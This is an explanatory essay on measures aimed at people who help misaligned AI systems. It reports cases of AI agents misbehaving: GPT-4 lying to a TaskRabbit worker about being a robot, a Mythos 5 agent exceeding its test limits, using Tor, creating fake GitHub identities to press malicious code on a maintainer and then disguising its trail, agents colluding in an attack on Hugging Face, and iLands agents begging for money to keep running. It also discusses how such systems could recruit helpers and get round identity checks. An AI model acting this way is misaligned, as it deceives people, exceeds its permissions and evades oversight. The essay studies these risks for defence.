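# Measures aimed at people who help misaligned AI systems

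## Who are the human helpers of a misaligned AI, and why aim measures at them?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that acts on its own towards a goal that its developer and its user did not intend. The usual remedies are technical. Developers try to train systems that do not pick up such goals, and to monitor and shut down the ones that do. An AI system has no hands, passport or bank account of its own, and it may get people to supply them. A helper is any person whose acts advance a misaligned AI's aims, whether or not the person knows it. Governments and companies can also act on helpers and the services they use, through identity checks, duties to report suspicious activity, disclosure rules, public education, criminal law and efforts to draw devoted followers away from the AI.

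Experts disagree about how much the world will need such measures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts contributed to, some researchers consider it implausible that AI systems will ever operate outside anyone's control, while others think such a loss of control could end in human extinction.

### Misalignment, misuse and AI agents

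Writers on AI risk commonly separate misalignment from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system for a wrongful purpose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists both among the standard categories of risk, along with "structural" risks. The boundary depends on how misalignment is defined. Bengio and colleagues call a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system that writes a fraudster's emails might meet that definition, since society objects to fraud. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, count only systems that autonomously pursue a goal contrary to that of their developers or users. Under this narrower definition, the fraud is a case of misuse, and the fraudster is the obvious person to prosecute.

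Misalignment and misuse can look very similar from outside. In a scenario from *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a user tells an AI system to "make me lots of money", and the system sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to register the company and organise its meetings. The user is shocked. This is misalignment, because the user never asked for a crime. If the user had ordered the pyramid scheme, it would have been misuse, but the hired people would have done exactly the same work.

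The system in this story is an AI agent, which means it pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, email or a payment account. In Krook's example, a chatbot can tell a traveller which train to take from Paris to London, whereas an agent books the ticket.

Agents can also book people. RentAHuman is a gig platform, that is, a website through which strangers get hired and paid for single tasks, and its makers built it for AI agents as the customers. One agent's listing, which Krook quotes, asked for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of Soho House in Barcelona at 19:30 on 13 February 2026 with a cold Pepsi. The whole errand, including buying the Pepsi, was to take half an hour at most. Nothing about it is sinister. But whoever takes the job sees a listing and a payment, and would see the same listing and the same payment if the agent were serving some purpose that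 David knew nothing about. (How much of the demand on the site really comes from machines is unclear. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* noted that people often seem to set up or test the tasks themselves.)

### What an AI system may need people for

The idea that a misaligned AI would seek human help predates these websites. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists computing power, money, automated infrastructure, human labour, and social influence, whether open or disguised, as resources such a system would find useful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how "rogue AIs" could gain power by persuasion, or by strengthening human allies in return for protection and resources.

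An AI agent most obviously needs people for physical action. Hired people can drive, carry things and meet other people. Krook adds that they can also sense things for an agent, as when a courier reports whether food smells bad before delivering it. Qazinform lists tasks offered on RentAHuman, including collecting parcels, photographing places, testing hardware and signing documents.

An AI system also needs people to sign for it because it has no legal standing, and a robot body would not change that. The law treats it as software or property, so someone else has to be the tenant, director or licence holder. In 2026 the San Francisco startup Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two people. But the company itself signed the three-year lease, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow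 Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), and its staff helped with the permits. Andon Labs is also the two workers' formal employer, as Fortune (2026) reported.

A misaligned AI would also need verified accounts, since much of the internet is open only to users whose identity some firm has already checked. Luna got its job listings online within minutes partly because it could upload Andon Labs' articles of incorporation to prove that the business was real, according to the company's blog, which The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* repeats. An agent that hires through an ordinary gig platform likewise uses a credit card or login that its user has given it. If the user withdrew those credentials, a misaligned agent would have to find another person's.

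A misaligned AI may also need someone to receive, hold or pass on money, as money mules do for human criminals. Cryptocurrency reduces this need but doesn't remove it. RentAHuman pays its workers mostly in stablecoins, tokens whose value follows an ordinary currency, so an agent can pay wages there without a bank account. But a landlord or a hardware supplier may well insist on a bank transfer.

Computing power matters most to a system that keeps running after its developer has tried to stop it, because it then needs servers that the developer does not control. It could get them by hacking, buying or renting. Cloud providers check customers' identities before renting to them, and Bengio and colleagues reported that AI models could not reliably pass these checks. The tests were published in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The system would not have to pass the checks itself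 if a person rented the servers in their own name.

The last item is influence inside an organisation, which gig workers cannot supply. Dassanayake and colleagues look at AI systems that a developer uses in-house, where employees still make the final decisions. An employee could widen the system's access or argue its case in a meeting.

### Four kinds of helper

These people can be grouped by what they know and why they act. The table applies both criteria to a single act, renting a server in one's own name and passing on the password.

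| Helper | What the person knows | Why they act | Renting the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Does not know that the task serves a harmful aim | Ordinary pay, or a favour | Believes a small company has hired a remote assistant |
| Wilfully blind | Suspects that something is wrong and avoids finding out | Usually pay | Notices that the fee is three times the going rate and asks nothing |
| Sympathetic | Knows that an AI is asking, without sharing a harmful aim | Pity, liking or a sense of fairness | Thinks it cruel that a company should delete the system |
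| Committed | Knows the AI's aim | Shares it | Wants the system out of its developer's reach so that it can succeed |

The transaction looks the same to the cloud provider in all four rows, but what would have stopped it differs. A warning might have been enough for the unwitting helper, but it would tell the people in the last row nothing new. Only helpers who know what they are part of count as accomplices.

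A helper can know that an AI is giving the instructions without knowing what they are for, and vice versa. Everybody who signs up at RentAHuman knows that an AI is giving the instructions, since that is the site's selling point, but they may not know the purpose. At Andon Labs' shop, some applicants understood the job but did not realise that an AI was interviewing them.

Sorting helpers by motive fits a scheme from Dassanayake and colleagues, who divide the ways an AI system might sway people into deception, persuasion and incentives, and split incentives into rewards and threats. Deception produces unwitting helpers. Rewards suit the wilfully blind, although a large enough reward might also recruit someone who knows all the facts. Persuasion works on the sympathetic and the committed. Dassanayake and colleagues note that employees could come to believe that an AI system deserves moral consideration,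 conclude that its restrictions are wrong, and help it in good faith. People who help because an AI system threatens or blackmails them raise separate questions, since they are also its victims.

The number of people in each row is mostly guesswork. For potential unwitting helpers, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) cites RentAHuman's own count of 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries within two weeks of its launch, though registered workers have not necessarily completed a job. On sympathy, Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Their report's estimates imply some 700 million weekly users, so this would be around a million people. However, being attached to a chatbot is far from breaking a rule for it, and Bengio and colleagues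 say that nobody knows how common the wish to free AI systems from restrictions is.

Helpers can also move from one category to another. By the fifth odd delivery for the same anonymous client, a courier has had reason to be suspicious. Someone who at first feels sorry for an AI system may come to share its aims.

### The case for acting on helpers

Courts can jail people who help a misaligned AI system, but not the system itself. Short of that, police can identify these people, platforms can warn them and banks can refuse them accounts. In the pyramid scheme case, Krook argues that under current law the system has no legal personhood, the user did not intend the crime and the developer did not foresee it. The hired workers are therefore the only people a court might convict, and only if they knew enough.

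Another reason to aim measures at human helpers is to slow their recruitment. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* observes that security threat models have long assumed that attackers must recruit accomplices slowly, through criminal forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts. A marketplace that software can operate directly removes most of that delay. Measures aimed at helpers would restore some of it whether the customer is a misaligned AI or an ordinary criminal, so a platform could turn down a suspicious job without determining which it is dealing with.

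Measures aimed at human helpers may also still work when technical remedies have failed. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether current alignment research will suffice as systems grow more capable. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download and run, it cannot switch off the copies. But a copy that tried to rent computing power from a cloud provider would still face the provider's identity check.

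One proposal would weaken the premise that only people can suffer consequences. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses the "A-corp", a legal entity through which AI agents could openly acquire resources and whose assets the law could confiscate. If legislators created A-corps, penalties could target those assets and not only the human helpers. However, an agent that stayed outside the scheme could still have human helpers.

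### The case against

Measures aimed at helpers do not fix the misaligned AI system itself. If a bank closes a helper's account, the system keeps running with the same goal and can look for another helper.

An AI agent that loses a human helper may easily find another. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* compares marketplaces like RentAHuman to the services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to try to keep out bots. Those services let software buy human perception in bulk, and the paper argues that the same is happening with physical errands. At RentAHuman's rates of roughly $25 to $70 an hour, an agent can replace a courier for little money.

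A misaligned AI may not need human helpers at all. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* ties the value of human labour to the role people still have in the economy and to how much automated infrastructure a system can control. A system that hacks into servers doesn't need a person to rent them. In scenarios where a rogue AI bargains with powerful allies, the helper might be an organisation or a state, and identity checks would do little to stop a state from helping.

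Tight checks on mainstream platforms could also drive the activity out of sight. *How to Count AIs* argues that sophisticated misaligned agents would seek resources in any case, and would turn to less visible ways of getting them if they had no legal channel. The checks would burden the platforms' honest users whether or not this happened.

These objections apply more to some helpers than to others. An AI system could replace an errand runner within an hour, but not an engineer with access to a developer's internal systems, and perhaps not a person with a clean record who will lend a verified account for months. The case for acting on helpers is therefore strongest when they provide something scarce, and weak when almost anyone could do the task. It will probably also weaken over time, because helpers matter most while AI systems can recruit people but still need them, and nobody knows how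 long that period will last.

### Where a measure can act

Someone could intervene at five points in the Pepsi errand. The first is recruitment, when an agent posts the listing and a worker answers it. A warning would apply here, as would a rule that the listing must disclose its author. The second is the identity check, when platforms and other firms decide whom to accept as a customer and what proof to require. The third is payment. RentAHuman holds the fee in escrow until it releases it to the worker's digital wallet, while an ordinary platform would send it through a bank or card company. Any of these firms could stop or report the payment. The fourth is the task itself, when the worker, or a shop that sells the materials, may notice that something is wrong. The fifth is the aftermath, when investigators trace people, prosecutors charge them, and friends or counsellors may try to talk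 a devoted helper out of doing it again.

Firms at several of these points can use a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a firm verifies who its customer is, before and during the business relationship. A bank does this when it asks for a passport before opening an account, and when it checks the customer again after unusual account activity. A gig platform can check both the people who post jobs and those who take them, a payment firm can check its account holders, and a cloud provider can check whoever rents its servers. These checks establish who the customer is, but it is harder to establish whom the customer is acting for, and an unwitting helper with a genuine passport and nothing to hide will pass.

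## Have AI systems already got people to work for them?

### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known unwitting helper of an AI system is a freelancer on the gig platform TaskRabbit. The story came out in March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4, which the nonprofit Alignment Research Center had tested beforehand. In the popular version, told in Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023), GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, so it messaged the freelancer for help. The freelancer asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the freelancer sent the answer.

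The testers set up far more of the TaskRabbit episode than the popular version suggests. Their transcript, the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, includes the prompt, in which they told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a fake name ("Mary Brown"), a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher clicked and typed on its instructions, interpreting them generously when they were ambiguous.

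The model wrote the job description and offered $20, and the freelancer opened the account in about 15 minutes. But logging in required solving another CAPTCHA. The model then wrote a line proposing to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher deleted that line and wrote instead that the freelancer knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The testers allowed this sort of help at the time because they wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond what the model could manage alone.

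However, the model lied without being told to. When the freelancer jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. Its prompt did include a fake name, which may have encouraged deception. The freelancer accepted the excuse and solved the puzzle, but the puzzle timed out before the model could enter the solution, and the researcher ended the test.

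In *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, the critic thinkingaides objects to "sensational accounts" of a lying AI that manipulated a worker into doing its bidding. The objection is fair about the recruitment, because the testers chose the plan, the platform and the payment. The test is therefore weak evidence that a 2023 model would have sought human helpers by itself. It is better evidence about the freelancer, who had grounds for suspicion and asked the right question, but was satisfied by two sentences about bad eyesight.

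### Experiments on compliance

One freelancer is a small sample, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on thousands of people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Paid online participants chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and the researchers did not tell them which. In the three experiments about policy, the AI systems shifted participants' opinions further than any group of humans did, including elite competitive debaters who had picked the topics and prepared for hours.

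The fourth experiment comes closer to recruiting a helper, because donating meant giving up money. Each of 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 of them talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,019 talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for the same charity. The other 341 chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Compared with the neutral chats, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

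The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more, and faster. In the opinion experiments it wrote almost 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. An AI agent that recruits people by text could exploit its speed and output, as well as people's difficulty in spotting false claims.

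But few requests are easier to grant than giving part of a small windfall to a famous charity. The researchers could also no longer detect any effect of the conversation when they offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later. This fading matters more if a misaligned AI needs somebody to keep a bank account open for a year than if it needs a single errand. The AI could keep talking to that person, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations about donating.

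Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied a longer relationship, though with very few people. Their subject was romance scams, where criminals spend weeks befriending a victim before asking for money. They told volunteers that they would chat on WhatsApp with two people for a week, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was an AI agent that was instructed to deny being an AI and added small typos and delays to pass as human. On the seventh day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% (about ten people) installed it for the AI and 18% (about four) for the human.

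With numbers this small, a few different decisions would have changed the result a lot. The comparison has other problems. The two partners recommended different apps, a productivity app from the AI and a puzzle game from the human, and some people may have preferred the first. The human partners were university employees, not scammers, who had six hours of training and took part as one of their work duties. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of all their messages, which seems the hardest result to explain away. Several briefly wondered whether this partner was an AI, but nearly all of them talked themselves out of it.

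In both experiments the researchers had told the AI system to win people over, so neither involved a misaligned AI. Participants were not asked to do anything they would have thought wrong. The experiments provide some evidence of how readily people do small, innocent-looking favours for a stranger without knowing that it is software, which is mainly relevant to unwitting helpers.

### Fake identities on GitHub

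In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had tried to manipulate people without being told to. It had given several models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with open access to the internet and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs and found that agents in 10 of them had taken 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond what the test allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were steps in one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

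That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Outsiders can propose changes to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve them. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged its proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent strangers messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful programs. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of this.

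In 2026 the agent came up with a false name and the idea of using a person, both of which the testers had to supply in the 2023 TaskRabbit test. AISI had wanted neither. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI said it had never before seen an AI system deceive a real person this seriously without being prompted to.

AISI itself urges caution. It had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge could not be solved within the rules, although other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI also says in its technical report, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. An agent that mistakes a maintainer for part of a simulation is less alarming than one that knows the maintainer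 is real, but it puts the same pressure on the maintainer.

AISI set the goal of solving the challenge, and the agent chose means that nobody wanted. Krook's pyramid scheme has the same structure, so it seems reasonable to treat the two alike when judging whether a misaligned AI was seeking a helper. The maintainer would have been an unwitting helper, and one of the few people able to approve changes to the project. Ordinary code review by a careful person protected the project. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

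### Emails from iLands

Outside of tests, people such as the shop staff at Andon Labs and the couriers on RentAHuman work for AI agents, but these are ordinary jobs done openly. The iLands affair of 2026 was more unusual because AI agents wrote to strangers and asked for money to keep themselves running.

The startup PawLogic, founded by Kaixin Tang, built and launched iLands in July 2026. (Futurism journalist Tangermann could not independently verify Tang's identity.) Users create the agents in a phone app, and the platform provides the infrastructure they run on. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) explains that everything an agent does uses up tokens, the units AI companies use to meter the text a model processes. An agent without tokens goes dormant, though the platform preserves its memories and possessions. Agents can earn more tokens by working for people or for each other.

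Many of the agents looked for customers by email. *The Worst Spam Emails* (Tedium, 2026) describes more than a dozen messages that its writer received in three days, with offers to do his research for around $25. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun, which had been trying to earn its "first $20" and described looking for work as "a survival mechanic for me". Yun's profile picture seemed to show a child. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness and welfare, counted about 40 emails in a week. He said in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) that nearly all opened with a reference to his research and that most asked for a donation or paid work.

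These agents did not hide that they were AIs. They appealed to pity, and they wrote to Sebo, whose published work suggested that he might take their interests seriously. This was a crude search for sympathetic helpers, and it doesn't seem to have worked. Yun reported no orders in 26 days, and according to Koebler the lack of income was a common subject of the emails. This evidence comes largely from the agents' own sales pitches, so it may be wrong. It also comes from journalists and academics who get a lot of email, and they are probably harder to persuade than people already attached to an AI persona.

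The AI in the donation experiment did much better, but the researchers paid people to stay in the conversation, which typically lasted ten minutes, whereas someone who receives an email can delete it in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such long exchanges are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

The iLands agents are also a doubtful case of misalignment. Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, but the company was reviewing its own product. Nor did the emails need orchestrating. PawLogic had built a system in which agents must earn money or stop, and had advertised them as working "for humans and themselves", so begging emails were a predictable result. They are a nuisance, and perhaps a precursor to something worse, but a recipient who sent Yun $20 would have paid for some more computing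 and harmed nobody.

### Attacks without human helpers

No person in these cases did serious harm on behalf of a misaligned AI. The AISI incident came closest, but the person refused. The lack of a documented case is only limited reassurance, because people who help an AI unwittingly have no reason to report it. AISI could reconstruct what its agents had done because it had the full records of their runs, which the strangers the agents dealt with did not have.

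Another possible reason is that AI agents can do a lot of damage without people. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that many of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. The published accounts mention no human helper. DHInsights similarly contrasts the AISI incident, in which an agent manipulated people, with the earlier ones, which it describes as "machines attacking machines".

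Other incidents from that summer look similar. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, noted in its August briefing that a Meta model had compromised another organisation's systems and that the Kimi K3 model had used a misconfigured test environment to reach outside resources. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of showing off when they disclosed their own incidents. That suspicion is less plausible for AISI, which has no model to sell.

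An agent can also turn to other agents for help. The Hugging Face attackers did, and one of the agents in AISI's test posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Even in 2023, GPT-4 proposed handing its CAPTCHA to a copy of itself before the researcher steered it back to the freelancer. Identity checks on people or warnings to gig workers would not have affected any of this.

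The GitHub case differs from the Hugging Face one because a person decided what went into the open-source project, so the agent had to try to influence that person. Hackers can enter a server without anyone's consent. If companies get better at keeping AI agents out of their computers, misaligned systems may have more reason to approach the people who can let them in.

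## What does the fight against money mules and hired saboteurs show?

Human criminals and intelligence services also need people to act for them where they cannot safely go themselves, and they often recruit strangers online. Police have caught thousands of money mules, who move other people's criminal proceeds through their own accounts. Researchers have identified more than 170 people involved in arson, surveillance, vandalism and similar acts in Europe on Russia's behalf, many of them recruited over the messaging app Telegram. None of these people is known to have worked for an AI, but their cases have produced statistics and court records, which cases of recruitment by AI systems so far have not.

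### How criminals recruit a money mule

Recruitment of money mules usually starts with a job offer or a romance. *Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), lists unsolicited emails, dating scams and offers of easy money among the common first approaches. FDIC OIG, the watchdog of the US agency that insures bank deposits, warns job seekers about remote work as a "payments processor". *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), from the British fraud prevention service Cifas, reports that recruiters also overpay people who sell things online, which leaves the seller with extra money to send on.

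Mules then use a bank account they already have or open new ones, and they don't need any expertise. In an older notice, IC3 explained that mules are told which banks to visit, how many accounts to open and of what type, and how much to withdraw each time.

SecurityWeek repeats an FBI example in which a fraudster posing as an Army captain stationed overseas told a man he had met online that he was arranging his journey home and needed help receiving and sending some funds. After $10,000 reached the man's account, he got instructions to withdraw it in small amounts and send it to a woman in Texas. Many transfers are much faster. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* cites an analysis by RUSI, a British defence think tank, which found that over half of the money entering mule accounts moves on within an hour.

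A mule who answered a job advert normally expects a cut of the money, while one who thinks he is helping a girlfriend may expect nothing. Once the bank blocks the account, the recruiter can stop replying and find somebody else, but the police can trace the account to the mule because it is in the mule's name. IC3 warns that mules can face criminal charges, damaged credit and trouble opening accounts. Some recruiters also threaten mules and their families with violence to keep them working.

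### The FBI's three classes

The FBI divides mules into unwitting, witting and complicit. Unwitting mules believe that they are helping an employer or a romantic partner, so they correspond to unwitting helpers of misaligned AI systems. Witting mules, whom IC3 calls "willfully blind", ignore warning signs, for example by opening more accounts after bank staff have warned them. They correspond to wilfully blind helpers.

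Complicit mules know what they are part of, and some advertise their services or recruit others. This makes them accomplices, but not quite committed helpers. A committed helper shares the aim, while a complicit mule may not care what the gang does with its money as long as he gets his share.

Sympathetic helpers have no counterpart among the FBI's classes of money mules. The man who helped the Army captain may have acted out of affection, but the captain did not exist. A sympathetic helper already knows that the request comes from an AI, so revealing this would not stop them. We can therefore learn from mules about people whom a misaligned AI deceives or pays, but very little about people who feel sorry for it.

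According to IC3, people who knowingly act as money mules generally start out unaware of the fraud. A bank's warning gives an honest person a reason to stop, and anyone who carries on after it will find it harder to plead ignorance. American authorities mostly treat mules according to what they knew. When the US Justice Department announced action against more than 3,000 mules, it said that it prosecutes those who knowingly help fraudsters and educates the unwitting. But IC3 warns that even unwitting mules can face prison.

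### Many mules, few recruiters

Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinates regular operations against money mules, working with banks and with police forces in about 25 countries. The third operation lasted five days (AEB, *159 arrests and 766 money mules identified in global action week*, 2017). The ninth ran in phases in June, October and November 2023 (European Banking Federation, *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*). Figures for the operations in between come from the European Banking Federation (2020, 2021) and its *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022).

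| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Mules per recruiter | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 766 | 59 | 13 | 159 |
| 2020 | 4,031 | 227 | 18 | 422 |
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 57 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 39 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 23 | 1,013 |

Police found at least 13 mules for every recruiter, and in 2021 the ratio was 57 to 1. This is partly because one recruiter can run many mules. But mules are also easier to find, since a mule has a bank account in a real name, while the recruiter may be in another country and known only by a username.

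It is hard to tell from these operations whether recruitment fell. The later rounds lasted months, so they would have turned up more mules than the 2017 round even if the number of mules had stayed the same. The swings in the number of mules found after 2020 could reflect how hard police and banks looked.

British figures cover whole half-years, but they count only the suspected cases that banks and other firms file to a national database run by Cifas. Credit Connect's *Young adults account for 64% of cases indicating money mule activity* (2023) gives 17,286 cases for the first half of 2023. Filings fell by 17% in the first half of 2025, though analysts warned against taking this as a fall in mule activity. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) gives more than 13,000 cases for the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier.

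The 69% rise is probably less dramatic than it sounds. It implies some 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025, and Cifas members recorded over 22,000 in the whole year. If both figures count the same thing, roughly 14,000 cases came in the second half, so the first half of 2026 had no more cases than the six months before it. Cifas also introduced a new filing category for mules, and its director of intelligence attributes the rise in fraud cases partly to better reporting.

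Young people still make up most of the British cases. Those aged up to 30 accounted for 64% in early 2023, and those under 30 for 57% in early 2026. None of this is clear evidence that years of arrests have made mules harder to recruit, though there might have been even more mules without the arrests.

### Arson for hire over Telegram

Hired saboteurs are a closer match than money mules for the people who might run errands for an AI, because their recruiters want physical work done. The counter-terrorism institute ICCT keeps data on such cases jointly with the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) covers 151 incidents in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. Of the 172 perpetrators it identifies, about 95% had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. All but one acted at least partly for money.

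Officials told the Financial Times that Russia's intelligence services turned to criminals, migrants and the unemployed for sabotage after European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers (reported in The Moscow Times, 2026). The expulsions may well have been worthwhile, since amateurs bungle more than trained officers, but they did not end the sabotage.

The largest group of recruits in ICCT's data had roots in the former Soviet Union. Many were refugees from Ukraine, and most were short of money. Forty-four of the 172 recruits had criminal records and eleven were under 18. About half had travelled to the target country just for the job, often for a few hundred euros.

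RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, based on a November 2025 workshop with investigators and other experts, reports that recruiters offered a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for murder. When workshop participants posed as recruits on Telegram, the recruiters asked for little more than a copy of a passport, did not verify it, and let them choose from a list of tasks. ICCT found that recruiters often began with small, simple jobs and raised both the pay and the seriousness of the crime over time.

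The recruiters often cheated the people they hired. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius received a used car but not the €10,000 he had been promised. Russia's security service, the FSB, claims in Kommersant's *ФСБ* (2026) that Ukrainian handlers recruited 39 young people through "quick money" groups on Telegram, then blocked or underpaid them. The FSB has an interest in putting people off such work, but its account matches the European one.

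Recruits varied in how much they knew about who they were working for. ICCT classes 26 as "believers" with a clear pro-Kremlin stance, and all but one of these knew they were working for Russian intelligence. Many of the youngest recruits did not know who the client was. In one case, after an arson attempt failed, handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. An AI system could similarly invent a different purpose for each audience.

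### The London warehouse fire

The best public record of such a chain is the Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025). Earl was a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester. In 2023 he joined a Telegram channel linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation under state control, and an account called "Privet Bot" offered him paid missions. One was to burn down a warehouse in east London that handled goods for Ukraine. Earl passed the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves, who passed it to a friend from college, Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in two more men, one of whom found a driver. On 20 March 2024 they set a fire that did about £1.3 million of damage.

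Only Earl knew at the time why anyone wanted the warehouse burned. The others in the plan knew it was arson but not whom it was for, except the driver, whom the jury acquitted of knowing involvement. The judge compared those who knew only about the arson to a burglar who steals a locked case and "doesn't much care" what is inside. She still treated the fire's connection to terrorism as making their crime somewhat worse, and sentenced the three men who carried out the arson to between eight and ten years. Reeves and Mensah showed interest in further work after learning who was behind the first job.

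Even a full trial did not settle Earl's motive. ICCT lists his group among the believers, but the judge found that he acted mainly out of greed and that his approval of Russia's war "may have been role play". If a court and a research institute can disagree about a man whose messages they have read, a gig platform is very unlikely to be able to tell helpers' motives from a job application.

Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire, and Reeves and Mensah the week after that. CCTV had recorded Mensah and another man at the warehouse, and Mensah had filmed the fire on his phone and streamed it live to Earl. Earl had deleted messages and told others to do the same, but enough messages survived for the Crown Prosecution Service to prove that another contact, Ashton Evans, had known about the offending and failed to report it.

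A remote recruiter cannot see whether the job is done, so he asks for proof, which investigators can also use as evidence. In UA.News' *Russian agent sentenced to 15 years for setting fire to Ukrzaliznytsia equipment* (2026), an unemployed Ukrainian burned railway equipment and filmed it for his handler. Investigators later found evidence of the collaboration on his phone. An AI agent that hires people would often need photographs or video to check that the job was done.

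Most of this evidence helped police only after the damage was done. A summary of ICCT and GLOBSEC's earlier report, *Russia’s Crime Terror Nexus*, counts 89 attacks carried out and 21 foiled. The true share of foiled plots may be higher, since police don't publicise all of them. ICCT says the campaign "has not abated".

Russia has punished its own saboteurs harshly. The 39 people in the FSB's announcement received terms of 10 to 26 years. Yet convictions there have risen more than a hundredfold since the full-scale invasion, according to The Insider's *Number of sabotage convictions in Russia up more than 100-fold* (2026). Some of the increase surely comes from more eager prosecutors, but long sentences have evidently not stopped people from taking the jobs.

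### How far the analogy goes

In all these cases a remote recruiter hires people he has never met, usually for small sums, and can replace them if they are caught. In OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'*, Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence research centre, described recruiting saboteurs through social media as "trash fishing". Few people respond to the offers, but making them costs almost nothing.

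An AI system could make recruitment even easier. A human recruiter can send the same advert to thousands of people but can hold only a few conversations at once, and a romance scam takes weeks of their time. An AI could hold all of those conversations at the same time. Even if only a tiny share of people agreed, the number of helpers could grow faster than the number of police officers available to find them. But mass recruitment is conspicuous. The iLands agents' begging emails soon reached journalists, and someone who recognises a suspicious offer can report it.

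A misaligned AI might also treat its helpers better than human recruiters do. Reeves and Mensah spent weeks trying to get Earl to pay them, and some of RUSI's experts want awareness campaigns to stress that recruiters treat people as expendable. That argument would lose its force if the recruiter were an AI that had enough money and always paid on time.

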